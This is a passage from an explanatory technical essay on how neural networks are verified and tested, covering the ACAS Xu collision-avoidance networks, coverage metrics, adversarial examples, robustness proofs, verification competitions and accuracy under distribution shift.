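For example, engineers might want to prove that the altitude network's output y is at least 0.3 whenever x1 exceeds x2 by at least 0.3. A violation would need x1 − x2 ≥ 0.3 and y < 0.3. The first condition makes x1 − x2 positive and x2 − x1 negative, so h1 equals x1 − x2 and h2 is zero. Then y equals x1 − x2, which is at least 0.3. This algebra rules out a violation for all of the infinitely many inputs that meet the first condition.

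In that example, the condition settled which units were above zero. When it leaves some units undecided, the solver may have to consider both possibilities for each, so n undecided units can produce 2ⁿ cases. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids most of this work by starting with trial values that may break the max(0, z) rule at some units and repairing them one at a time. It splits a unit into two cases only after repeated repairs have failed. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

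Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. In about eight hours, they proved that 42 networks never issue a clear-of-conflict advisory when an intruder is directly ahead, under stated conditions. Proving another property, a limit on the clear-of-conflict score when the intruder is distant and slow, took about 110 hours for 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on four more. In one network, the solver found an input that produced an advisory inconsistent with the table, confirming a fault that had also appeared in simulations.

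Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 of 36 networks. The property was mistaken, and the engineers accepted the networks' behaviour because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory.

*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are often used for images. Proving properties of a network can be useful, but it does not show that the network matches the table everywhere.

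### Checking every grid point

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, ran the networks on every grid point to check that they agreed completely with the table. Wherever a network's advisory differed from the table's, they stored the table's advisory in a separate correction table. In flight, the system checks the correction table for the current grid point and uses the network only if the point is not there. They call the combination a Safety Net.

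*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) introduced two simplified systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. HCAS holds both aircraft's speeds constant, so its 40 networks need only three inputs each.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| Networks agree with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
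| Points needing correction | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
| Original score table | 40.6 MB | 1,220 MB |
| Networks | 3.2 MB | 1.4 MB |
| Correction table | 1.5 MB | 221.4 MB |
| Safety Net in total | 4.8 MB | 222.8 MB |

Christensen and colleagues report an almost thousandfold reduction in size for HCAS, but their baseline is the 4 gigabytes that the full ACAS X would need. Compared with the score tables of the same simplified systems, the Safety Nets are about eight times smaller for HCAS and five times smaller for VCAS. Even this comparison favors the Safety Nets, because they return only an advisory, whereas the original tables hold a score for every option, which ACAS X uses to combine advice when there are several intruders. A plain list of advisories at one byte each would take about 2 megabytes for HCAS and 35 for VCAS, in each case less than the corresponding Safety Net. A more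 compact correction table could reduce VCAS to an estimated 20 megabytes.

The method still works as a way of checking a network. The combined system returns the table's advisory at every grid point even if the network is poor, because a worse network only needs more corrections. Christensen and colleagues trained each network five times and kept the best run, but any of the five, once corrected, would have given the same function on the grid, differing only in the amount of memory used.

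They also trained and tested the network on the same data. This is harmless here because the grid contains every input the network will ever receive, but it would be a serious mistake for most networks, which have to generalize to new inputs. Engineers would still need to repeat the check on the aircraft's own computer, where rounding could change which of two nearly tied advisories the network selects.

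### Between the grid points

Real aircraft can be anywhere between grid points. In HCAS, the distances on the grid are 25 feet apart near the aircraft but 8,000 feet apart at the far end, and the directions are 9 degrees apart. The Safety Net first rounds each measurement to the nearest grid point, so the network receives only inputs that have been checked. However, an advisory that is right at the grid point may be wrong for an intruder thousands of feet away from it.

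If engineers left out the rounding, agreement at the grid points would guarantee nothing about the inputs between them. Take a network with one input:

y = 100 × [max(0, x − 0.4) − 2 × max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, x − 0.6)]

It returns 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 but 10 at x = 0.5, so checking only the first two points would reveal nothing unusual.

A table can also produce surprises between its points if the software blends neighbouring scores. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, point this out for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, which advises pilots to climb or descend. Invented scores for two neighbouring points show how it happens:

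| Advisory | First point | Second point | Halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Descend | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Clear of conflict | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Halfway between the two points, the system, which involves no network, would give no advice, even though that is not the best choice at either point.

An earlier Safety Net by Damour and colleagues (2021), which Christensen and colleagues describe, covered the space between the points. Damour and colleagues divided the inputs into boxes and used verification tools to try to prove that every advisory the network could give inside each box was consistent with the table. Boxes without a proof went into the correction table. The guarantee was stronger but covered fewer situations, because all 304,000 boxes had fixed speeds and no remaining vertical separation. Christensen and colleagues covered eight time values and added the vertical system,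 but only point by point.

### When the table is wrong

A network that matches the table perfectly also copies its mistakes. Jeannin and colleagues looked for mistakes in a version of the ACAS Xa table. They first proved, for two aircraft flying straight, which advisories would keep them apart in any given position. Then they compared the result with the table at all 648.6 billion combinations of its grid values.

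Assuming that pilots take three seconds to react, the table's advisory was safe, or no better one existed, at 97.7% of the points. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, a different advisory could have been safer. In one case, the aircraft was climbing and would have crossed the intruder's altitude well before the two met. The table's advisory was not to climb. Levelling off led to a near-collision about 20 seconds later. The main cause was a poor estimate of the time until the two aircraft met, and the developers began improving that part of the system.

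The 2.3% is not a collision rate, because the analysis assumes that a pilot follows one advisory indefinitely, whereas ACAS X would often correct the advisory a few seconds later. Many of the points may also be very rare in real flight.

Engineers have to model the aircraft's motion to find out whether a sequence of advisories prevents collisions. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid and worked backwards from every possible near-collision. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder flying straight. Within about a minute they found encounters that ended in near-collisions, and these also occurred when they ran the original networks without rounding. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. Random testing would have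 been a poor way to find such cases, because 1.5 million simulations produced an average of 0.07 near-collisions when the two aircraft began at different altitudes.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the aircraft using it flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes. They tested only the networks, so the failures at lower speeds could come from the table's logic or from the networks' errors in imitating it.

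A network can disagree with the table and still be safe. Julian and Kochenderfer's VCAS networks gave the table's advisory only 94.9% of the time, but the researchers proved that the networks would prevent every near-collision with an intruder in level flight, provided that pilots responded at once and within set limits. With a three-second delay, near-collisions became possible because the networks kept reversing their advice. Adding a conventional rule against second reversals solved the problem.

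### What the network itself changes

Engineers have a complete specification and a small input space here, so they could check the network's behaviour even though its weights are unreadable. Unreadable weights therefore do not by themselves prevent verification, and neither does using a neural network.

Decision trees, a more conventional form of compression, would have needed the same check. They are chains of if-then rules that a person can follow one at a time. Julian and colleagues also tried these, and trees of up to 100 megabytes chose the wrong advisory at more than 6% of the grid points. Engineers would have had to find and correct those errors too, and the trees had so many rules that being able to read each one would have been little help.

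Bak and Tran note that rounding the inputs makes a network of any size or design behave like a large lookup table. The method depends on having few inputs. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion grid points, compared with 53,792 for each HCAS network. At their measured speed of 20 microseconds per grid point, one processor could still check one such part in about seven hours. A network with ten inputs of 40 values each would take about 6,600 years.

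A table could not list every possible camera image, since even 28 by 28 pixels in pure black and white allow about 10²³⁶ images. Coarser rounding would shorten the table, but it would also erase the pedestrian or runway sign that the component has to find. ACAS X avoids this problem because sensors and tracking software reduce the outside world to seven numbers before the network receives any input. The checks on the network do not cover errors in those numbers.

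Language models have a similarly vast input space, and the right output is often unclear. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues observe in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that properties of generated text are harder to define than those of a classifier, and that standard verification benchmarks include only models with up to a few million weights. The engineers of ACAS X could compute a table because they could write down how aircraft move and how bad a collision is compared with a false alarm. Nobody has an equivalent description of what a pedestrian looks like in every possible image, or of the best answer to every possible question.

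## Robustness tests and proofs: how much of the input space can be checked

The ACAS Xu networks have so few inputs that a computer can run them on every grid point. An image classifier commonly takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which consists of 150,528 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. Each number has 256 possible levels, so there are about 10^362,507 different images.

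Ordinary code can also have too many inputs to test. If the altitude program takes two 64-bit integers, it has 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3 × 10^38. A computer running a billion tests per second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. The size of the input space alone therefore doesn't distinguish networks from code. In both cases engineers can test only a tiny share of the inputs and need some reason to believe the component will also be right on the rest.

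### Dividing inputs into cases

In code, the branches often supply that reason. Suppose the altitude program works like this:

if x1 ≥ x2 then gap = x1 − x2, otherwise gap = x2 − x1

if gap > 300 then warn

The two branches divide the 2^128 inputs into four classes. Within a class the program does the same calculation for every input, so a reviewer can reason about all of them at once. For example, whenever x1 is the larger altitude, x1 − x2 is the size of the gap. Testers can try a few inputs from each class and some at the boundaries, such as gaps of 300 and 301 feet.

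This kind of argument can miss faults. The largest signed 64-bit integer is 2^63 − 1. If x1 is close to that limit and x2 is negative, the difference can exceed it, and on most computers the result then wraps round to a negative number. The program gives no warning even though the gap is enormous, and four tests, one per class, could easily miss the fault. But a reviewer who knows how the computer subtracts can work out exactly which inputs cause it, and a programmer can make the program reject altitudes that no aircraft could reach.

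Testers measure how thoroughly they have exercised a program's structure. Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that the tests have run. For the most critical aircraft software, DO-178C requires a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage. Take a program that warns if the gap exceeds 300 feet and either the autopilot is on or the crew has asked for warnings. This decision has three conditions, and the tests must show that each one can change the outcome by itself:

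| Test | Gap over 300 feet | Autopilot on | Crew request | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the gap, tests 1 and 3 only in the autopilot, and tests 3 and 4 only in the crew request. Four tests are enough, although the conditions have eight combinations. With n conditions, testers often need only n + 1 tests instead of 2ⁿ. If the programmer had written "and" instead of "or", the program would give no warning in test 1. The measure is useful because each condition comes from a requirement, which also specifies the correct outcome. Full coverage still doesn't prove the program correct, because the program could pass all four tests and contain the overflow fault.

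### Counting active units

The altitude network has no such cases written into it. Every input passes through the same three lines of arithmetic, so a single test runs all the code. *TensorFuzz* (2018) observes that coverage methods for ordinary programs do not apply straightforwardly to networks.

Pei and colleagues proposed a substitute in *DeepXplore* (2017) called neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's units that at least one test input activates. A unit is activated when its output exceeds some threshold, such as zero. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage.

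In the altitude network, the input (5, 3) activates h1 and (3, 5) activates h2, so two tests reach 100%. They would also expose the badly trained version that returns 1 for (5, 3). Neuron coverage can help, then, but it is easy to defeat. Suppose training has produced three more units:

h3 = max(0, x1 − 10)

h4 = max(0, x1 − 11)

h5 = max(0, x1 − 12)

y = h1 + h2 + h3 − 2·h4 + h5

The network correctly returns 2 for (3, 5) and 3 for (13, 10), and these two tests together switch each of the five units both on and off. But it returns 4 for (11, 8), where the gap is 3. The contributions of the extra units cancel when x1 is below 10 or above 12, but not in between. The fault appears only in on/off combinations that neither test produced, such as h3 on with h4 and h5 off. Five units have up to 32 such combinations, and each additional unit doubles that maximum.

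A fault in code can also go unnoticed in an untested combination of branches. But a reviewer who found a program treating altitudes between 10,000 and 12,000 feet differently from other altitudes would look for the requirement behind it and find none. In a network, training sets the points at which units switch on, and engineers usually cannot match any of them to a requirement.

The evidence for neuron coverage was never strong. *DeepXplore* compares it with line coverage of the Python code, using ten random inputs, and concludes that neuron coverage is a much better measure. But line coverage is easy to improve on, because a network runs essentially the same lines for every image. Ten thousand test images of handwritten digits activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the units in three networks, but *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs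 activated nearly all of a network's units. It also reports that faulty behaviour in corner cases remained even after full coverage. The coverage figures probably differ so much because of differences in the networks and in the threshold for counting a unit as activated.

Researchers then tried finer measures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines one that divides the range of values each unit took on the training data into k sections and counts how many of these the tests reach. With narrow enough sections, this would catch the fault at (11, 8), because testers would have to try small positive values of h3. But it still covers each unit separately. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a test set with higher coverage isn't necessarily good evidence that the network withstands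 small changes to its inputs.

### Small changes that add up

Szegedy and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2014) that a change too small for people to notice could make a classifier mislabel an image. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave an explanation that requires little more than addition.

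Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. It has 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1, and its weights have an average size of 0.1, some positive and some negative. Nobody may change any input by more than 0.01. Changing one input moves the score by only about 0.001. But if every input with a positive weight goes up by 0.01 and every input with a negative weight goes down by 0.01, all the effects point the same way, and the score rises by

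1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1

If the directions are random instead, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change is about 0.001 × √1,000, or 0.03, when all the weights have the same size. A score 0.5 below the threshold for a different label would almost certainly stay below it through a million tests with random noise, but the directed change would push it over. With 150,528 inputs and weights of the same size, the directed change would be about 150.

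The calculation doesn't depend on training. A conventional program that adds up 1,000 weighted inputs would have the same weakness, but most decisions in conventional code depend on far fewer numbers. The argument applies only approximately to a real network, which isn't a single weighted sum. A network of max(0, z) units is exactly linear only while no unit switches on or off, so the argument works best for very small changes. It explains how the tiny effects of many input changes can add up, but it doesn't imply that all networks are equally sensitive.

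Hundreds of proposed defences followed. Many blocked only particular attacks, and better attacks then broke them. The most successful approach has been adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues put into its standard form in 2018. At each step the training program searches for a small change to the image that raises the loss as much as possible, then adjusts the weights so that the network does better on the altered image.

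### Accuracy under attack

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attack methods. Some of the methods have full access to the network, and others use only its outputs. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after the attacks have searched for a change within a stated limit that would cause an error. A limit of 8/255 allows each pixel's red, green and blue values to change by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

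In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared ordinary classifiers with all 186 entries in four of the leaderboard's categories. The table shows the most robust entry for each of three image collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 10 and 100 classes, respectively.

| Images | Limit | Most robust entry, unaltered images | Most robust entry, under attack | Best ordinary classifier, unaltered images |
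|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

These were still the leaders in July 2026, although the newest entry dated from 2024. The ranking may have stayed the same partly because of a lack of new submissions. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, improved robust accuracy on all three collections by guiding adversarial training with the internal activity of an image generator.

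Robust classifiers are less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. The last column of the table exaggerates the difference, because the best ordinary classifiers also use different architectures. Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or closely related design and found the robust ones 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average.

Robust accuracy of 100% is not a realistic target either. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier work in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off near 90% as networks and training sets grew, partly because some altered images fooled people too. The test assumes that every image within the limit keeps its original label, but if an altered picture of a cat looks like a dog to most people, "cat" may no longer be the right answer.

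### What verification tools can prove

Surviving AutoAttack shows only that a few search methods found no input change that causes an error, while a proof covers every change within the limit. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) defines a network as locally robust at an image x with the correct label y if it returns y for every input within a distance ε of x.

The leading tools use bound propagation, which calculates limits on each unit's output, layer by layer, for a whole range of inputs at once. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the altitude network never returns more than 1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The difference d = x1 − x2 then lies between −1 and 1, so h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1. Adding the two upper limits gives y ≤ 2, which isn't good enough. Sloping limits do better:

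h1 ≤ (1 + d)/2

h2 ≤ (1 − d)/2

When the tool adds these, d cancels and leaves y ≤ 1, which proves the property for infinitely many inputs. In larger networks even sloping limits are often too loose, so the tool splits units into their on and off cases, as Reluplex does, and calculates tighter limits for each case.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how well such tools perform. In the main part of the competition, 13 tools competed on 3,373 questions, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Almost a third of the questions concerned very small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights. α,β-CROWN settled 91% of the rest.

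It settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, each within a 116-second limit. Some of these questions had once taken days, although today's tools also run on faster hardware. The table gives the winner's results for some other tasks.

| Task | Weights | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Database and video-streaming predictions | 33,000–37 million | 194 | 0 | 0 |
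| Settings for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ImageNet photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small photographs, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The first three tasks have properties that resemble engineering requirements. For the aircraft parts, some properties require the predicted life to stay within an expected range when the sensor readings lie in given ranges, and others require the prediction to move in the right direction when a reading changes. For the power grid, the network's settings must not violate physical limits by more than a tolerance. The properties for the photographs and traffic signs require only that the label stay the same when the pixels change a little.

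A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has 138 million weights and takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, and the winner proved all 18 properties, some of which allowed every pixel to change. The transformers have only about 70,000 weights but use operations that are harder to bound, and 77 of their properties remained unresolved. These results don't show how often a proof would succeed on an ordinary photograph, because the people who chose the properties had removed many easy ones.

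Another of the competition's benchmarks gives a better idea of how often robustness can be proved, because its designer first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks trained to be provably robust. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, one network labelled 57.19% of unaltered images correctly, and the tool could prove robustness for 35.49%. It ran out of time on only 1.34%, so more time would have changed little. With a limit of 2/255, the figures for a network of the same design were 83.54% and 66.04%. The RobustBench leader still labels 75.28% of images correctly under attack at the 8/255 limit, but that figure covers only known attacks. Engineers currently have to choose between a network that is more accurate under attack but has no proof and a less accurate one that has a proof.

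The tools can also be wrong. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they cannot check the answer "proved" this way, so it stands unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. The tool NeuralSAT gave 94 incorrect answers or unusable counterexamples, and the winner gave one. On the transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, 77 more than the winner. These proofs may be right, but the benchmark contains few known counterexamples that could expose a false one. A long-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is for tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Many tools also reason about exact arithmetic, whereas a computer rounds its results and so runs a slightly different function.

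Vibecheck came second. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. It settled 3,108 questions and gave no incorrect answers.

### Pixels and pedestrians

Suppose an engineer proves that a network gives a particular photograph of a pedestrian the same label when any or all of the image's values change by up to four brightness steps each. Each value can then take nine levels, so the proof covers about 10^143,640 images, far more than any test campaign could check. But covering every possible image would take at least 10^218,867 such proofs.

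A robustness proof doesn't need to cover every image, since most are visual noise. But the images that matter are not close together in their pixel values. If a pedestrian in a dark coat moves one pixel to the side in front of a white wall, the values along the edge of the coat can change by more than 150 steps, so the next frame from the same camera may fall outside the range of the proof.

Proofs about camera movement are similarly limited to very small changes. One set of 100 properties in the competition concerns a camera that moves or turns inside a room, and the winner proved 93 of them. The movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre, and the rotations on the scale of 0.00025 degrees.

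The more basic difficulty is defining what engineers would have to prove. Robustness requires the label "pedestrian" for every image within a certain distance of a given photograph, while recognition requires it for every image that shows a pedestrian. Engineers can define the first set of images arithmetically, but nobody has a definition of the second that a verification tool could use. A network that answers "no pedestrian" to every image never changes its label, so it would pass any test for stability alone. Robust accuracy guards against this by requiring the right label on each test image, but it covers only the test images and others very close to them. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) concludes that classifiers can withstand attacks without sorting images into categories as people do.

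Researchers have tried to define the second set with another network. In one benchmark, an image generator draws the view from a car with a vehicle ahead. One number sets the distance to the vehicle, and four others vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and each property requires the estimate to stay close to the distance given to the generator. Of 21 such properties, the winning tool proved eight and found counterexamples to 12. Such a proof covers a range of pictures with a recognisable meaning, which is nearer to what a car maker needs. But it covers only pictures the generator can draw, and engineers still have to show that those resemble real roads.

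A proof about conventional code also depends on its specification. A proof that a program correctly computes the gap between two altitudes wouldn't reveal a faulty altimeter. But the specification covers every pair of altitudes, so the proof can too. Programmers who wrote a pedestrian detector by hand, with rules about edges and body shapes, would also have no definition of "pedestrian" to prove it against.

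Pixel proofs are still useful for showing that a little sensor noise cannot change the label of a given image, and a counterexample is a definite fault that engineers can investigate.

### Parnas and the trouble with discontinuity

An older argument suggests that networks should be easier to trust than code. In 1985 David Parnas, a computer scientist with long experience of military aircraft software, resigned from a panel advising the US government on missile defence. He explained in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) why he thought nobody could make the required software trustworthy. One of his reasons applies to software in general.

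Traditional engineering, he wrote, deals mostly with analog systems, which engineers describe with continuous functions. Such systems hold "no hidden surprises", because small changes in the input always cause correspondingly small changes in the output. An engineer who has tested a bridge with loads of 10 and 11 tonnes can be fairly sure about 10.5. Digital systems lack this property, but the early ones had so few states that engineers could test every state. Computer hardware has many states, but it consists largely of copies of small circuits, each of which engineers can test completely. Software has even more states, little repetition and no continuity. He thought better technology would not remove this difference.

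On this account, most neural networks are in the same category as the bridge. Multiplication, addition and max(0, z) are continuous, so any network built only from these operations is too. A network also repeats one simple unit thousands of times, like the hardware that Parnas considered reliable. But the repetition doesn't help much, because each unit has different weights, so we learn little about one unit by testing another.

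Continuity by itself promises less than Parnas's description suggests. It guarantees that a small enough change in the input has a small effect, but the change may have to be extremely small. In the example with 1,000 inputs, the score is a continuous function, and moving every input by 0.01 still shifted it by 1. What engineers need is a limit on steepness. Suppose no score can change by more than L times the distance that the input moves. If the top score leads the next one by m, the label cannot change until the input has moved at least

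m / (2L)

The lead is divided by 2 because one score can fall while the other rises. With a lead of 0.6 and L = 1, the label cannot change at distances below 0.3. With L = 100, as in the example, the limit is 0.003.

Every network of max(0, z) units has such a limit, but finding a useful one is hard. The simplest method multiplies the limits of the layers. If each of ten layers can triple a difference, the product is 59,049, which may be far above the true steepness. Some researchers therefore build networks with low limits from the start. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends this approach to networks with a billion weights and reports better results than earlier designs on nearly every measure. An earlier network did better at the largest of three distances on CIFAR-10, where its labels were provably correct for 49.0% of the test images. That distance is equivalent to changing every value in an image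 by about two brightness steps.

A classifier's label, the output that matters, also isn't continuous. The scores vary smoothly, but the label jumps when one score overtakes another. Parnas called systems like this hybrid, meaning that they behave continuously within each of a small number of states. For an image classifier, though, nobody can say in advance where one label's region ends and the next begins. Some networks also contain jumps inside. The traffic-sign classifiers in the competition round many of their internal numbers to −1 or 1, and no tool proved any property of them.

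Engineers thus generalize from tests differently for code and for networks. If they know how steeply a network's output can change, they can reason from closeness. When the correct label for one image leads by a clear margin, the network gives the same label to all images within a calculable distance. In code, closeness proves nothing by itself. A program could contain the line "if x1 = 4096 then gap = 0", and tests at 4,095 and 4,097 would not reveal it. But engineers can reason from the program's cases, each of which may cover inputs that are very far apart. For example, the argument that the gap is x1 − x2 whenever x1 is larger holds whether the difference is 2 feet or 20,000.

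Engineers can reason about the altitude gap both from how close an input is to tested ones, because the function's output changes gradually, and from the function's cases, because somebody understands them. This holds whether the function runs as a program or as a network. Engineers can't inspect a sign detector's cases, so they have to rely on closeness to tested inputs. But they can place tests close together throughout the input space only when a component has few inputs, as in aircraft collision avoidance.

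## Field measurements: performance when the data change

A robustness proof covers only images almost identical to one the engineers already have. In use, inputs can change far more, for example when a hospital changes how it prepares tissue samples or a summer breaks temperature records. To measure the effect, researchers compare a frozen network's accuracy on data like its training data with its accuracy on data from changed conditions.

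### Three ways for data to change

Suppose a hospital uses a model to warn of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail. The input x is a patient's age, temperature, heart rate and blood test results, and the right answer y is whether the patient has sepsis. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, divides distribution shift into covariate shift, label shift and concept shift.

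Covariate shift changes how often different inputs occur but not how they relate to the outcome. If the hospital opens a ward for elderly patients, the model receives more data from older patients. Any given set of readings still indicates the same risk of sepsis, but the model may do badly if its training data included few such patients.

Label shift is a change in how common each correct answer is. Suppose a model sounds an alarm for 60% of patients with sepsis and 10% of the others. If 2% of 1,000 patients have sepsis, 12 alarms are correct and 98 are false. If 7% have it, 42 are correct and 93 are false. The share of alarms that are correct rises from 11% to 31%, although the alarm rate within each group stays the same.

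Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. If doctors adopt a stricter definition of sepsis, a patient whose readings used to meet the definition may no longer meet it. A model that isn't updated will keep giving the old answer. Nobody can detect the shift from the inputs alone, because they may look the same as before.

A move to another hospital usually brings all of these changes at once.

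### A second test set for ImageNet

Even an unintended change in the data can lower accuracy. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to rebuild the ImageNet test set as closely as they could. They collected photographs uploaded to Flickr, the original source, at around the same time as the originals, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. Then they ran existing classifiers on 10,000 of the new photographs.

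Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. The best classifier of the time dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. These drops are too large to be due to chance, because the sampling error with 10,000 photographs is only about one point.

Another suspect was overfitting to the old test set, which developers had used for years to choose between designs. If that were the cause, later classifiers should have lost more than earlier ones. In fact the better classifiers lost slightly less, and the ranking hardly changed. The new scores closely followed a line:

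new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Recht and colleagues concluded that their photographs were slightly harder to classify than the originals. When they kept only the easiest photographs from their pool of candidates, the classifiers scored almost exactly as they had originally. A subtle difference in how people selected photographs had lowered accuracy by about as much as the field had raised it in five years.

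The accuracy of Fisher vectors, the leading method before neural networks, fell from 35.1% on the original photographs to 24.1% on the new ones, so the drop was not limited to networks. The scores are now out of date, since newer classifiers do much better on the original photographs.

### Hospitals, cameras and continents

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten data sets in which the conditions change as they do in real use. The table shows how the standard networks of the time performed on five of them. The figures are accuracies, except for the animal photographs, where the score (macro F1) gives rare species as much weight as common ones.

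| Task | Change | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue images | new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Naming animals in photographs | new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Land use in satellite images | later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Detecting toxic comments | worst demographic group instead of the average | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Completing program code | new projects | 75.4 | 67.9 |

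A lower score on new data does not prove that the shift caused it, because the new data may be harder for any network, as satellite images of some regions might be. To check this, Koh and colleagues trained a second network on a mixture that included images from the new conditions, then tested both networks on those conditions. The second network scored 48.6% and the first 32.3%, so most of the gap between them came from missing training data.

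These gaps are larger than a typical shift would produce, because Koh and colleagues chose data sets with large drops in performance. They left out several realistic shifts that had little effect on performance, including one in which a network recognised objects on roads in new locations.

They also tried three training methods designed to cope with shifts. On the tissue images, ordinary training scored 70.3% at the new hospital, while the special methods scored between 59.5% and 68.4%. The methods helped with toxic comments, where the best of them raised the score for the worst group from 56% to 70%. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that an earlier comparison of 14 methods was similarly disappointing, and that most of the previously reported gains came from inconsistent testing.

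### Accuracy on the line

The straight line that Recht and colleagues found appears in many other shifts. For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data. After they stretched both scales near 0% and 100%, a straight line explained 99.6% of the variation between models on the rebuilt ImageNet test and 98.4% on the satellite images.

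When accuracy on shifted data was plotted against accuracy on familiar data, older methods lay on the same lines as neural networks. These methods included logistic regression, which computes a single weighted sum of the inputs and converts it into a probability. On these shifts, networks therefore lost no more accuracy than simpler learned models that were equally accurate on familiar data.

The line is useful to engineers because a model that improves on familiar data will probably improve on shifted data too. But it did not hold for the tissue images, where networks that scored 95% at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% at the new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the relation, so that models with better scores on familiar data do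 worse on shifted data. A developer therefore has to test at the new hospital to know whether the line holds there.

### Larger models, wider training data

One way to reduce the gap is to train on so much data that few inputs are unfamiliar. Miller and colleagues compared networks pretrained on ImageNet with networks trained from scratch. Pretraining changed the relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the changed data for classifiers of animals, but not for classifiers of satellite images.

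Large models that handle both images and text are trained on far more data than that, but their accuracy still drops sharply on some tests. *OODBench* (2026) asks them yes-or-no questions about images, with equal numbers of each answer, so guessing scores about 50%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 93% on familiar images, 58% on one shifted set and 42% on a harder one. Google's Gemini scored 88%, 52% and 35%. Scores below 50% suggest that many images in the harder set actively mislead models, so that set probably overstates how often models err in ordinary use. Both models are also well behind today's best.

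A high score on shifted data can also mislead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a model may look robust because the test resembles its pretraining data. If a network was trained on a large part of the internet, outsiders usually cannot tell which inputs are new to it.

### A sepsis alarm used in hundreds of hospitals

In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies medical records software, released a model that warns of sepsis. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

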